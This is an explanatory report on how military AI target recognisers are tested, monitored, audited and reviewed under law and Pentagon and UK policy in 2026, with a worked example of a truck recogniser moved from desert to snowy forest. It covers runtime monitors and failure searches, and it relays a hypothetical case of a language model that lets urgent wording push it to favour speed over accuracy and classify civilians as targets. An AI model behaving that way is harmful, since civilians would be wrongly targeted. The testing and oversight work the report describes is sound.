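The tester begins with the model's stated operating conditions, which are the places, sensors, seasons, target types and tasks for which officials have approved it. The headquarters supplies the facts about the new region.

| | Approved use | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Open desert | Forest, fields, narrow tracks |
| Period | April to October | December to February |
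| Camera | Colour, by day | Colour by day, thermal at night |
| Civilian traffic | Cars, pickups, fuel tankers | Cars, tractors, timber lorries, snowploughs |
| Task | Search, with an analyst checking each flag | The same |
| Lowest acceptable recall | 80% | 80% |
| Highest acceptable false positive rate | 3% | 3% |

This comparison shows, before any test, that the old approval doesn't cover the new use. The Department of Defense separates two easily confused checks on data. Verification covers, among other things, whether the labels are accurate, and validation covers whether the data suit the intended mission. Desert footage with perfect labels would pass the label check but fail validation for a mission in a forest.

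The last two rows matter because a developer who is given no error limits will choose their own. The guidebook's example is a detector of chemical attacks. If the contract rewards only a high probability of detection, the developer will penalise misses heavily in training, and the device may give so many false alarms that no unit can use it.

A narrow description is also easier to test. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, contrast a tool that calculates what a sniper could see from a given point with demonstrations of language models that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence and send commands to vehicles. They expect users of products like these language models to apply them to tasks nobody has tested.

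A list of conditions is less informative for a learned model than for an aircraft. Pilots can rely on an aircraft to behave much the same at 3,000 metres as at 3,100, and engineers know from physics that its behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound. Learned models usually have no such theory. According to the Department of Defense, they can fail intermittently throughout the range of conditions, not just at the edges. The recogniser could therefore fail on a desert road that meets every entry in the first column.

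### Counting the test cases in each condition

Next, the tester sorts the existing test data by condition. The numbers below are videos that each show a different military truck.

| | Day, colour camera | Night, thermal camera |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 420 | 40 |
| Fields, no snow | 45 | 0 |
| Fields, snow | 6 | 0 |
| Woods, no snow | 34 | 0 |
| Woods, snow | 0 | 0 |

Of the 545 videos, 460 come from the desert and six show snow. An overall score would therefore be almost no evidence of how the model would perform in a forest in January. The tester also needs a second table for civilian vehicles, because the false positive rate depends on them. That table may turn out to contain no timber lorries.

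Such a table takes a day or two to make if the developers kept good records of where and when they filmed. But it can include only the conditions that somebody thought to list, and they may have missed trucks with white camouflage nets, or the stripes of shadow that low winter sun casts across a track. The number of videos in a cell can also overstate how well the data cover that condition. If a crew filmed all 34 woodland videos at one site on one afternoon, the videos represent woods in general poorly.

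Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible, so testers sometimes use a covering array, a smaller set of tests that includes every pair of conditions at least once. With five kinds of vehicle, three kinds of ground, snow or no snow, and two cameras, 15 tests would be enough instead of 60, since five vehicles on three kinds of ground make 15 pairs and the other conditions can vary within them. The array would probably omit some combinations of three, such as a timber lorry in snowy woods, and a model can handle snow and woods separately but fail when they occur together.

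### Holding out whole sites, cameras and months

The developers have footage from six sites: four deserts, one farming area and one wooded training ground. The tester asks them to train the model on five sites, measure its recall on the sixth, and repeat this with each site left out in turn.

| Site left out of training | Recall |
|---|---|
| Desert A | 91% |
| Desert B | 88% |
| Desert C | 90% |
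| Desert D | 86% |
| Farming area | 75% |
| Woods, autumn | 59% |

The average is 81.5%, just above the required 80%, but a programme office that reported only the average would hide the low score at the only site that resembles the new region. That score was 59%, or 20 trucks out of 34. Even if the 34 videos were independent, the 95% interval would run from 42% to 74%.

Developers can hold out a camera or a season in the same way, for example by training on footage up to September and testing on October. Holding out a whole site gives a much better estimate of performance in a new place than a random split does. However, each row of the table comes from a different model, trained on a different set of sites, so the table measures how well the training method works in new places, not how well the finished recogniser does. The sample is also only six sites, however many videos each contains,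 and it doesn't include a forest in winter.

### Estimating the error without labels

Suppose the army's drones have flown over the new region for several weeks and taken thousands of images of vehicles, but nobody knows which vehicles are military. The army can reweight the labelled test images so that their mix resembles the new images, then use the model's errors on the reweighted test images to estimate its error in the field. This uses the same weighting identity as the earlier calculation for haze and snow.

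Haze and snow were categories that a person could count. With raw images, engineers usually estimate the weights by training a second model to tell test images from field images. If that model gives image x a probability g(x) of coming from the field, the weight is

w(x) = g(x) / (1 − g(x)) × (number of test images / number of field images).

With equal numbers of both, an old test image with g = 0.8 has a weight of 4, so a mistake on it counts four times.

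Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this to selective labels, where an earlier decision determined which of the old cases have a recorded outcome. A case must then also stand in for similar cases that never got a label. If analysts established the truth about one in four vehicles of some kind, and that kind is three times as common in the field, each labelled one gets a weight of 3 × 4 = 12. With L for the model's error on a case, D equal to 1 if the case has a label and 0 otherwise, and π(x) for the chance that a case like x gets one,

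field error = average over old cases of w(x) × D/π(x) × L.

Large weights make this average unstable, since a few cases can dominate it. Their method therefore adds a model that predicts, from the features of a case, how large the recogniser's error will be. The calculation has two parts:

1. Average the predicted error over the unlabelled field cases. Suppose this gives 18%.
2. On the labelled old cases, subtract the predicted error from the actual error, and average the differences with the weights above. Suppose the actual error is 4 points higher than predicted.

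The estimate is 22%. If either the error predictor or the weights are accurate, mistakes in the other add little bias, because the remaining bias depends on the product of the two mistakes. If the weights are 10% too high and the predicted errors are 5 points off, the bias is about half a point.

The calculation needs four assumptions, each of which could easily fail for the trucks.

| Assumption | A way it could fail |
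|---|---|
| Among cases with the same features, those with and without labels have the same outcomes | Analysts checked only vehicles an informant had reported |
| The same features mean the same thing in both places | Foresters in the new region drive old army trucks |
| Every kind of old case had some chance of getting a label | Analysts never followed up vehicles filmed at dusk |
| No kind of field case is missing, or nearly missing, from the old data | No old video shows woods in snow |

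The data cannot reveal directly whether the first two hold.

Ulichney and Coston tested the method on intensive care records from four American hospitals. They trained a model on one hospital and estimated its error at the other three, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In the main experiment they used real patient characteristics but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error. They also made labels scarcer for older patients, who had the higher risk. Their estimates had the least bias at all three hospitals, while methods that corrected for only the differences in patients or only the scarce labels could be very inaccurate.

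A simpler method had about the same total error, which also includes random scatter, at two of the hospitals. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method had the lower error.

They then used real laboratory results, which existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. For one heart marker at two hospitals, the uncorrected error was significantly lower than their estimate, so an administrator who relied on it would expect the model to perform better than their method predicts. But untested patients had no results to check against, so this experiment can't establish which figure was right. In further simulations, all the methods became increasingly biased when a hidden factor influenced both labelling and outcomes, or when the same features came to predict different outcomes.

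None of this proves that the method would work in a war. The weights are far harder to estimate for an image, which has thousands of pixels, than for a patient described by a short list of recorded facts. An enemy may also disguise targets, a problem that doesn't arise in diagnosing patients.

The method breaks down in the forest. The second model distinguishes desert images from snowy woods almost perfectly, and it gives the few old images that look wintry a g of 0.99 or more. Each of those images therefore gets a weight of at least 99, and a handful of them determine the whole estimate. This failure is useful because it shows the tester that the old footage is inadequate for estimating performance in the forest and that somebody has to film trucks in the snow.

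The army drives its own trucks and some hired civilian vehicles through three snowy forests and films them by day. The recogniser flags 93 of 150 military trucks (62%) and 27 of 300 civilian vehicles (9%), failing both requirements. Engineers add the footage to the training data and retrain. In a second trial in other forests, the new version flags 176 of 200 trucks (88%) and 8 of 600 civilian vehicles (1.3%). If the passes are reasonably independent, the 95% intervals are 83% to 92% for trucks and 0.7% to 2.6% for civilian vehicles, which meet both requirements. Nobody has tested the thermal camera, so the tester drops night use from the proposal.

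### Searching for failures

A trial on ordinary days measures average performance. The Department of Defense recommends measuring worst-case performance separately, because it can require different methods.

To estimate average performance, testers measure it under a range of conditions and estimate what happens between them. Suppose recall is 88% when branches hide a tenth of each truck and 80% when they hide half. A straight line between the two gives 84% when three-tenths is hidden. This works if performance changes smoothly, but a learned model's performance may change sharply with a small change in conditions. Perhaps when about three-tenths of a truck is hidden, the shadows of bare trunks fall across it in stripes, and recall is only 41%. According to the guidebook, estimating between test points in this way tends to make such a system look more predictable than it is.

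Testers can look for a recogniser's weak spots with an automated search. The search starts with an image the recogniser gets right, changes something slightly, such as the angle of the shadows, and keeps the changes that lower the score, using each result to choose the next test. Real drones are too slow for thousands of such trials, so the search needs a simulator, and someone must first show that the simulated forest resembles a real one.

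A search that finds a failure proves that the failure exists but doesn't show how often it will occur. The striped shadows might appear for ten minutes a day or for most of the afternoon, and only field footage can show which. A search that finds nothing may have missed a failure elsewhere. Engineers can sometimes calculate a mathematical bound on the model's error. They might prove that changing a given image's brightness by up to 2% will not alter the model's answer. Such a proof is certain for changes that small, but real snow changes an image far more.

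Simple stress tests are still worth running because they take little effort. Engineers blur the test images, darken them or add artificial snow, and plot recall against the severity of the change. A steep drop in recall suggests that the model may fail in similar conditions in the field. If recall drops only gently, that is weaker evidence that the model will cope, since artificial snow may differ from real snow in ways that affect the recogniser.

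### Testing the model with its users

The retrained recogniser did well on video files stored at full quality. In use, the drone sends its video over a radio link that may compress it heavily in bad weather. The tester therefore runs the recordings through the real link and measures recall again before the analysts join the test.

In an exercise, two similar groups of analysts watch the same 80 clips, and only one group sees the recogniser's boxes. The testers know what every clip contains. They include many clips that the recogniser gets wrong, because a random selection would contain too few.

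| Clips | Without the recogniser | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 military trucks that it flags | 21 found | 29 found |
| 10 military trucks that it misses | 7 found | 3 found |
| 40 civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags | 6 mistaken for military | 18 mistaken for military |

With the recogniser, the analysts find 32 of the 40 trucks instead of 28. But they miss more of the trucks it has not boxed, and they accept three times as many of its false flags. Testing the model alone would not reveal either effect. The testers chose difficult clips, so they have to weight these results by how often each kind of case occurs in the field to predict performance there.

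In the Department of Defense's view, testers should find out whether people decided for good reasons as well as count right and wrong decisions, because an exercise can include only a small fraction of the situations a team will meet. They can record whether an analyst zoomed in before accepting a box, or ask which feature of the vehicle the analyst based the decision on. An analyst who accepts a correct box without looking scores a point in the exercise but will accept a wrong box just as easily. The guidebook treats measures of how well people and software work together as unfinished research.

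The test setting should resemble the real work, with the same number of flags per hour, the same screens and a night shift. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. Even a good exercise differs from war, because the analysts know that nobody will die, and soldiers who play the enemy may hide their trucks less well than an enemy who has watched the drones for a month.

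### Putting the evidence together

By now the tester has a coverage table, six site results, two winter trials, a list of failures and an exercise report. An official still has to decide whether this evidence is enough to approve the model. In an assurance case, the team states the overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each.

Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a widely used method for checking that a model is fit for a given use. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At every stage, the team produces evidence and argues that it is good enough. For example, the team has to argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

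A fragment for the recogniser might start from the claim that it is accurate enough for search by day in snowy forest when an analyst checks each flag.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The error limits suit the task | Exercise with analysts | Doubtful: they accepted 18 of 40 false flags |
| The test data cover the conditions | Second trial, at new forests | Supported for dry snow; no footage of a thaw |
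| The model meets the limits | 88% recall, 1.3% false positives | Supported |
| The model gets the same images in use | Recordings sent over the radio link | Supported |

This layout makes the weak points hard to overlook. A single figure of 88% would have hidden the problem with the analysts. The official could now refuse the recogniser, ask for more training, or approve it on condition that analysts write down a reason for each vehicle they accept.

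The main objection to assurance cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. A team whose job is to argue that a system is acceptable will look for evidence that it is, and a long, well-organised document can make a weak argument look strong. In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had been a paperwork exercise, undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

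An army can reduce the risk that an assurance case uses only favourable evidence by having a separate team argue that the recogniser is unfit, and by writing down before each trial what result would count against the claim being tested. If an 80% minimum appears in the document only after the second trial, a reader can't tell whether a score of 79% would have led to a refusal or to a lower minimum. A programme office can also pick favourable test scores without an assurance case, but with one, its written claims at least give critics something specific to challenge.

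### Recognising unfamiliar images

After the recogniser is approved and put into use in January, a monitor compares each new image with the training images, usually through the internal numbers that the model computes for each. If a new image is too far from the most similar training images, the monitor flags it as unfamiliar. Engineers might set the limit so that the monitor flags 5% of ordinary winter images, then check how many images of blowing snow or fog it flags.

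The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance, in which a decision module switches in real time between the learned model and a less capable but more dependable alternative. The module can check whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in development, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. The alternative to the recogniser is probably an analyst who watches the video without its boxes.

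A tester then has to check that the monitor detects trouble reliably, that the switch happens in time, and that the alternative works in conditions where the model fails. The guidebook mentions attention, fatigue and response time as problems if the alternative is a person. For example, if it snows hard for two days and the monitor rejects nearly everything, a unit that cut its analysts from ten to three when the recogniser arrived won't be able to watch all the video.

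The recogniser may still classify an unfamiliar image, such as one of an odd-looking truck, correctly. Comparing images also cannot reveal that a familiar green truck now belongs to a farmer.

### Letting the model abstain

Engineers can set a vehicle recogniser to give no answer when its two highest class scores are close together. Suppose it classifies 1,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong. If it gives no answer for the 200 vehicles where those scores are closest, and 76 of the mistakes are among them, it makes 24 mistakes in 800 answers, and its error rate falls from 10% to 3%.

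The improvement is real only if someone deals with the 200 remaining vehicles, which are mostly the hard ones. Anyone who reports the 3% should therefore also report that the model produced an answer in 80% of cases. Because abstention depends on the scores, it can't remove the mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

Conformal prediction is a more formal way to express uncertainty. The recogniser returns a set of classes instead of one, and the engineers choose how often the set must include the right answer. For a target of 90%, they proceed as follows.

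1. They take n labelled cases that played no part in training, called calibration cases. Here n is 99.
2. For each case, they calculate 1 minus the score that the model gave the true class. A high value means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the values and take number (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Here that is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new vehicle, they return every class for which 1 minus the score is at most 0.85, which means every class with a score of at least 0.15.

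If a model gives a vehicle scores of 0.55 for military truck, 0.35 for timber lorry and 0.10 for tractor, the analyst sees "military truck or timber lorry". This makes the uncertainty easier to notice than a figure of 55% would.

If the new vehicle comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its value is equally likely to fall in any position when all 100 values are sorted. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true class. This holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces larger sets.

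The 90% guarantee depends on the new case being exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that swapping it with any of them would not change the probabilities. A vehicle in the snow is not exchangeable with 99 vehicles in the desert. If the true class scores below the 0.15 cutoff for 40% of the vehicles in snow, the sets will include the right answer 60% of the time instead of 90%, and the display will not show the drop. Engineers can recalibrate with winter footage, but in a war the conditions may change again before they finish.

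Even where the guarantee holds, it is an average over all vehicles, so the sets might include the right answer for 95% of cars but only 40% of timber lorries. Engineers can calibrate each class separately if they have enough examples. The guarantee also doesn't mean that 90% of the vehicles with the single label "military truck" are military trucks. Suppose there are 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military trucks. Under a 90% guarantee, the sets can omit the right answer for 1,000 vehicles. If 500 of those are civilian vehicles labelled only "military truck", at least five in six vehicles with that label are civilian.

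### Audits

The monitor, the abstentions and the sets all use the model's own inputs and scores. To check whether the model is still accurate, someone has to establish the truth about a random sample of cases by other means, as in the random checks of scored people. For the recogniser, an analyst might get sharper images of 60 randomly chosen vehicles each month and classify them without seeing the model's outputs.

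An audit of 60 cases has about a 5% chance of finding no errors if the true error rate is 5% (0.95^60), and about a 30% chance if the rate is 2%.

The army also needs a rule for acting on the result, such as retesting the recogniser whenever an audit finds three or more errors.

| True error rate | Chance of finding no error | Chance of three or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 12% |
| 5% | 5% | 58% |
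| 10% | 0.2% | 95% |

The rule detects an error rate of 10% almost at once, but has a 42% chance of missing one of 5% in any one audit. A recogniser whose error rate stays at 2% has a 12% chance of triggering a needless retest each month, and a 78% chance of doing so at least once in a year. A higher threshold for retesting would cause fewer needless retests but miss more real problems. Only checking more vehicles can reduce both.

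An audit sample has to include enough relevant cases to measure the error of interest. If 1% of vehicles are military, a random sample of 60 will usually include none or one, which is too few to estimate recall. Auditors need separate samples of flagged and unflagged vehicles. They may be unable to establish whether some vehicles are military. The report should list these as unresolved, because leaving them out would make the error rate look more certain than it is.

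### When to retest or withdraw a model

Some reasons to retest don't depend on counting errors. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context units may use decision support software. It also recommends recertifying those units regularly and recording software flaws and user mistakes. The rules for the recogniser might look like this.

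| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Use outside the approved places, months or camera | Stop until testers have covered the new condition |
| New version of the model or the platform | Repeat all earlier tests |
| Three errors in a monthly audit | Retest within a week |
| More than 15% unfamiliar images for two days | Return to watching video by eye; film the new conditions |
| Report of civilian harm after a flag | Save the images and scores; investigate |

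After an update, testers should compare the old and new versions case by case as well as on average. Suppose the old version got 930 of 1,000 test vehicles right and the new one gets 940. The new version may have corrected 40 mistakes and introduced 30 new ones, some of them on ambulances. For models that keep learning while in use, the Department of Defense wants such repeat tests to cover worst-case as well as average performance.

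Somebody has to choose the triggers before the recogniser goes into service, because a unit that has come to depend on it will have reasons to explain away a bad audit. In late February the snow in the example starts to melt, and the forest turns into brown mud with white patches. The assurance case had no footage of these conditions. It is still winter, so the date alone wouldn't stop anyone from using the recogniser. The monitor might detect the change if the mud differs enough from the training images. If it doesn't, the first sign will probably be the next monthly audit, which could be four weeks away.

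## Who requires the checks and whether they are carried out

The winter trials, the exercise with analysts and the monthly audits in the forest example are good practice, but no treaty mentions them. International law requires states to review new weapons and take precautions in each attack, but lets them choose the tests. Defence ministries write the detailed testing rules and can change or waive them. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove many of its testing rules.

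### The weapons review

Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer of an autonomous drone needs to know how often its recogniser mistakes civilian cars for military vehicles, because the law bans weapons that cannot be directed at military targets. But the article sets no error limit and describes no test, and a state may keep its reviews secret.

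The United Kingdom has joined the Protocol, but the United States and Israel have not. The US has required legal reviews of weapons as its own policy since 1974. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a research paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, reports growing agreement that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, includes a basic duty to ensure that weapons can be used lawfully. It adds that few states carry out reviews and even fewer explain how.

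Lawyers disagree about whether a decision support system is a "means or method of warfare". On the narrow reading, it only informs a person, as a map or binoculars would, and the weapon is whatever that person then fires. On the broad reading, software that nominates targets is part of how an army fights, so the review should cover it. Kwik assumes the broad reading without arguing for it.

The narrow reading would, oddly, require a state to review a recogniser that steers an autonomous drone but not the same recogniser when it draws boxes on an analyst's screen. The analyst's ability to reject a wrong box is a good reason to treat the two differently if the analyst examines each box, but a poor one if the analyst has 20 seconds. The broad reading needs a limit, since few people would want lawyers to review a program that calculates an aircraft's range. A sensible limit would be to review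 only software whose errors can change who or what an army attacks.

### Precautions in each attack

Article 57 of the same Protocol applies regardless of how lawyers classify the software. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The US also accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

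Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that people wrongly regard decision-support systems as harmless aids. In their account of Israel's reported use, the software takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can limit or even exclude human involvement in legally important decisions.

The duty to verify targets gives an army a strong reason to test its models, because an officer who doesn't know that six out of seven flagged vehicles on a road are civilian cannot judge how much a flag helps to verify a target. But the duty falls on the people planning the attack and covers only what is feasible for them. A brigade's staff cannot organise a winter trial the night before an operation. If nobody tested the model earlier, every officer involved may have done what was feasible, and the army may still have relied on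 a model of unknown accuracy.

In *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 commentary, Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a law scholar, argue that technology can raise the standard by which lawyers judge an attack when it makes extra precautions feasible. An army that can check a thousand sites against recent images in an hour would then have less excuse for skipping the check.

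### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the best-known US policy on autonomy, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after activation, and as semi-autonomous if an operator must first select the targets or specific groups of targets. The directive generally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It also requires realistic testing.

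A decision support system can fall outside these rules because an operator still selects each target and a conventional missile hits it. The Maven Smart System could display a thousand candidate targets without making any weapon autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the definitions would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps on a commander's behalf.

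The boundary is also uncertain for weapons. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear under the directive whether the drones may now search for individual tanks. If they do, a recogniser has to identify which tanks belonged to the formation, a task it may never have been tested on.

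The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the directive's latest revision to January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. No updated text seems to be public as of November 2026.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has revised its joint targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says officials approved the revision in April without announcing it. A new chapter describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions. If practice moves toward such systems, more software could meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon,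 unless the update changes the definition.

### JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence chose a wider scope in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, and published the first part in November 2024. A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is an internal rulebook for the whole ministry. This one covers all AI in defence, from weapons to office software, so it applies to systems that only propose targets. Teams must deal with testing, safety and ethical risks throughout a system's life, and the main parts of the ministry must name senior officers responsible for AI.

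JSP 936 is broad enough to avoid the argument over what counts as a weapon, but too broad to specify how many ambulances a truck recogniser may misidentify. Each team still has to choose and justify its own limits. JSP 936 is also policy rather than legislation, so the ministry can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament.

### When a new review should start

Most states that review weapons do so before adopting them, but some conduct further reviews. According to Kwik, the UK reviews a weapon at the main stages of procurement and again after any change in its use or capability, and Belgium reopens a review when relevant new information appears. He argues that approval of an AI system should always be provisional because some of the system's errors will appear only in use.

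He gives two invented cases. In one, autonomous drones kill civilians because the recogniser misreads a local clothing pattern seen from a certain angle. In the other, officers under pressure type urgent requests to a language model that helps them assess targets. The urgent wording leads the model to favour speed over accuracy, and it wrongly classifies civilians as targets. Both systems had passed careful tests and did not change afterwards, so the failures only gave the army new information about them.

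Rules that call for a new review after a modification would cover neither case. Directive 3000.09 has one of the more thorough clauses of this kind, which applies to variants of approved autonomous weapons. The table compares that clause with Kwik's proposal.

| Event | Directive 3000.09 | Kwik's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers change the algorithm | New review if the difference is substantial | New review |
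| The army moves the system to a different environment | New review if the difference is substantial | New review |
| The enemy adopts new countermeasures | New review if the difference is substantial | New review |
| Users discover an error in an unchanged system | Not covered | New review |

After the new review, Kwik would withdraw approval from the language model, since it might respond to other moods as well, but would probably ban the drones only in regions where people wear such clothing. Because a legal review takes time, he also wants units in the field to look for errors, report them to one another and restrict a system themselves.

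The reports matter because one unit may see too few errors to notice a pattern. Suppose tests suggested that the drones get 1% of cases wrong, and a platoon finds one error in 20 cases. At a 1% error rate, a platoon would see at least one error in 20 cases about 18% of the time, so its commander would reasonably call it bad luck. But if ten platoons each report one error in 20 cases, the total is 10 errors in 200 cases, and the chance of at least that many at a 1% rate is less than one in 10,000. Only someone who receives all ten reports can see that the test result no longer holds.

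Kwik accepts that current law probably doesn't require repeated reviews after adoption, and that they would burden poorer states. An objection that is harder to answer is that the army learns from errors that harm civilians. He replies that no amount of testing could find every such error in advance. That is true, but an army could use the same argument to excuse not testing. He guards against this by assuming that the army has met all its duties before deployment.

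His proposal also depends on armies looking for their mistakes. He cites Hathaway and Khan, who found that US assessments after strikes were often slow and incomplete, and mostly recorded whether the attack had achieved its military aim. An army that doesn't count civilian deaths will rarely have a reason to start a new review.

### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) for the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. In it, he lists testing and certification, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring, among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

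The board can waive many requirements, but not the operational tests that US law requires for major weapon programmes before full production. The department's AI testing procedures are mostly in its own directives and manuals, which the board can waive. On a plain reading, the board could waive parts of Directive 3000.09 too. The memo does not require it to publish its waivers.

Hegseth also told the department's AI office, the CDAO, to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release. Vendors' ability to meet this target is to be a main criterion in buying models. He accepts the trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He orders that deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission be measured. The memo doesn't mention error rates, though a good measure of mission effect might include them.

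Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers in areas such as testing and contracting as "operational risks". Shoker and Dorsey present this remark as an attack on safety and legal practices. The reported remark is narrower than that, but in it Hegseth doesn't explain how the board will distinguish a useless barrier from a useful test.

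The June presidential memorandum makes the same push for speed but also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that it neither names an office responsible for ensuring this nor funds the work. That is slightly too harsh, because the memorandum gives the Secretary of War, through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. But applying a method to every new model is much more work than writing it, and officials have to publish the methods only if they consider it appropriate.

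Congress has meanwhile required more assessment. Under the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, the department must set up a team by June 2026 to oversee the assessment of AI models, and have a department-wide framework for assessing them by June 2027. The board cannot waive these duties, because they are in a statute. But the second deadline comes 17 months after Hegseth set the 30-day target, so many models could enter service before the framework exists.

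A later memo applies the same thinking to weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the version that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under that version, lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, and approvers must use test results that another service already has. Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) reports that Hegseth issued a corrected version in November.

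Reusing test results is sensible if the second unit has the same camera, ground and targets as the first. Reusing the desert results in the snowy forest would have been a mistake. The memo accounts for such differences by referring to the same use, so its effect depends largely on how narrowly officials define a use. The rule on safety reviews also has the gap that Kwik describes, unless officials count a newly discovered error in an unchanged system as a material change.

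### Staff for testing and civilian protection

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation so that someone other than the service buying a weapon would judge its tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services can still run tests themselves, but fewer independent people now check them.

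The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would go further for robotic and autonomous systems. It would create a command for them with its own budget and authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. One argument for letting the people who fight with a system test it is that they know best what it has to do. But a command that exists to spread autonomous systems would also judge whether they are ready. As of October 2026, the provision was only in the Senate's bill.

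The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps US forces avoid harming civilians and learn from cases in which they do, went from roughly 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Shoker and Dorsey take these figures from the department's annual report to Congress. They call this a cut of about two thirds, but a drop from 40 to nine is about 78%.

In the same report, the department says the centre developed an AI assistant and a layer of information on civilians for the Maven Smart System. In an Army exercise, the tools reportedly cut the time needed to validate such information by 97%. No outsider has verified this. If an analyst used to spend an hour on a site, a 97% cut would leave less than two minutes. The software may find the right records much faster, a real benefit, or the analyst may be checking less. To show which, the department would have to report how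 many sites analysts got right with and without the tools, preferably including some that had changed from military to civilian use, like the school in Minab.

### The case for learning from real use

Supporters of faster fielding make a serious argument that procedures written for aircraft, which stay in service for decades, are a poor fit for software that changes every few weeks. Soldiers without the new system may die while officials wait for another signature. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the current approach, agree that the department should have removed many of the old barriers long ago. A test range may also lack the mud, jamming and tired operators found in real use, so Hegseth's strategy relies on continuous experiments in the field, with feedback within days.

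This reasoning is most persuasive in the September memo. If a weapon fails to shoot down a hostile drone, the crew knows within seconds, and a commander can compare the danger of using an imperfect system with the danger of having none. The memo also allows temporary approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, so it still requires some testing.

Learning from real use is much harder when a model proposes people to attack, because strike records are a poor guide to its mistakes. Feedback that arrives within days will be mostly users' impressions. Users can tell whether the software is fast and easy to use, but not how many of its flags were wrong. Field experience can replace a test only if someone can independently establish the right answers.

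Kane and Chaudhry add that hasty evaluation may defeat its own purpose, because operators who are surprised by a model's faults will stop trusting it and work around it. They also point out that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has made no statement about their status. The demonstrations were meant to provide evidence that the faster approach works, though missing the deadline doesn't show that the tools are bad.

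### Language models that nobody tested for targeting

The companies that develop large language models test them extensively, though mostly not for military use. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or military decision support. The companies look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Recent laws tend to cover the same dangers, because legislators built on commitments the companies had already made.

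Shoker and Dorsey also object to how the companies test. A developer typically gives the model a fixed set of questions in calm conditions. In a headquarters, the answer also depends on the data the model receives, the screen, the officer, the chain of command and the time available. Shoker and Dorsey therefore want testers to examine the model and all of these factors together. They conclude that states should have to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, instead of waiting for evidence of harm.

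Part of this gap is hard for the companies to close because they don't have the classified intelligence reports or the target lists, and they may not know what an officer asks the model to do. The armed forces have this information, so they are better placed to run the tests. A company could still test whether its model invents details when it summarises long reports, or whether urgent wording makes it less careful, since neither test requires classified data.

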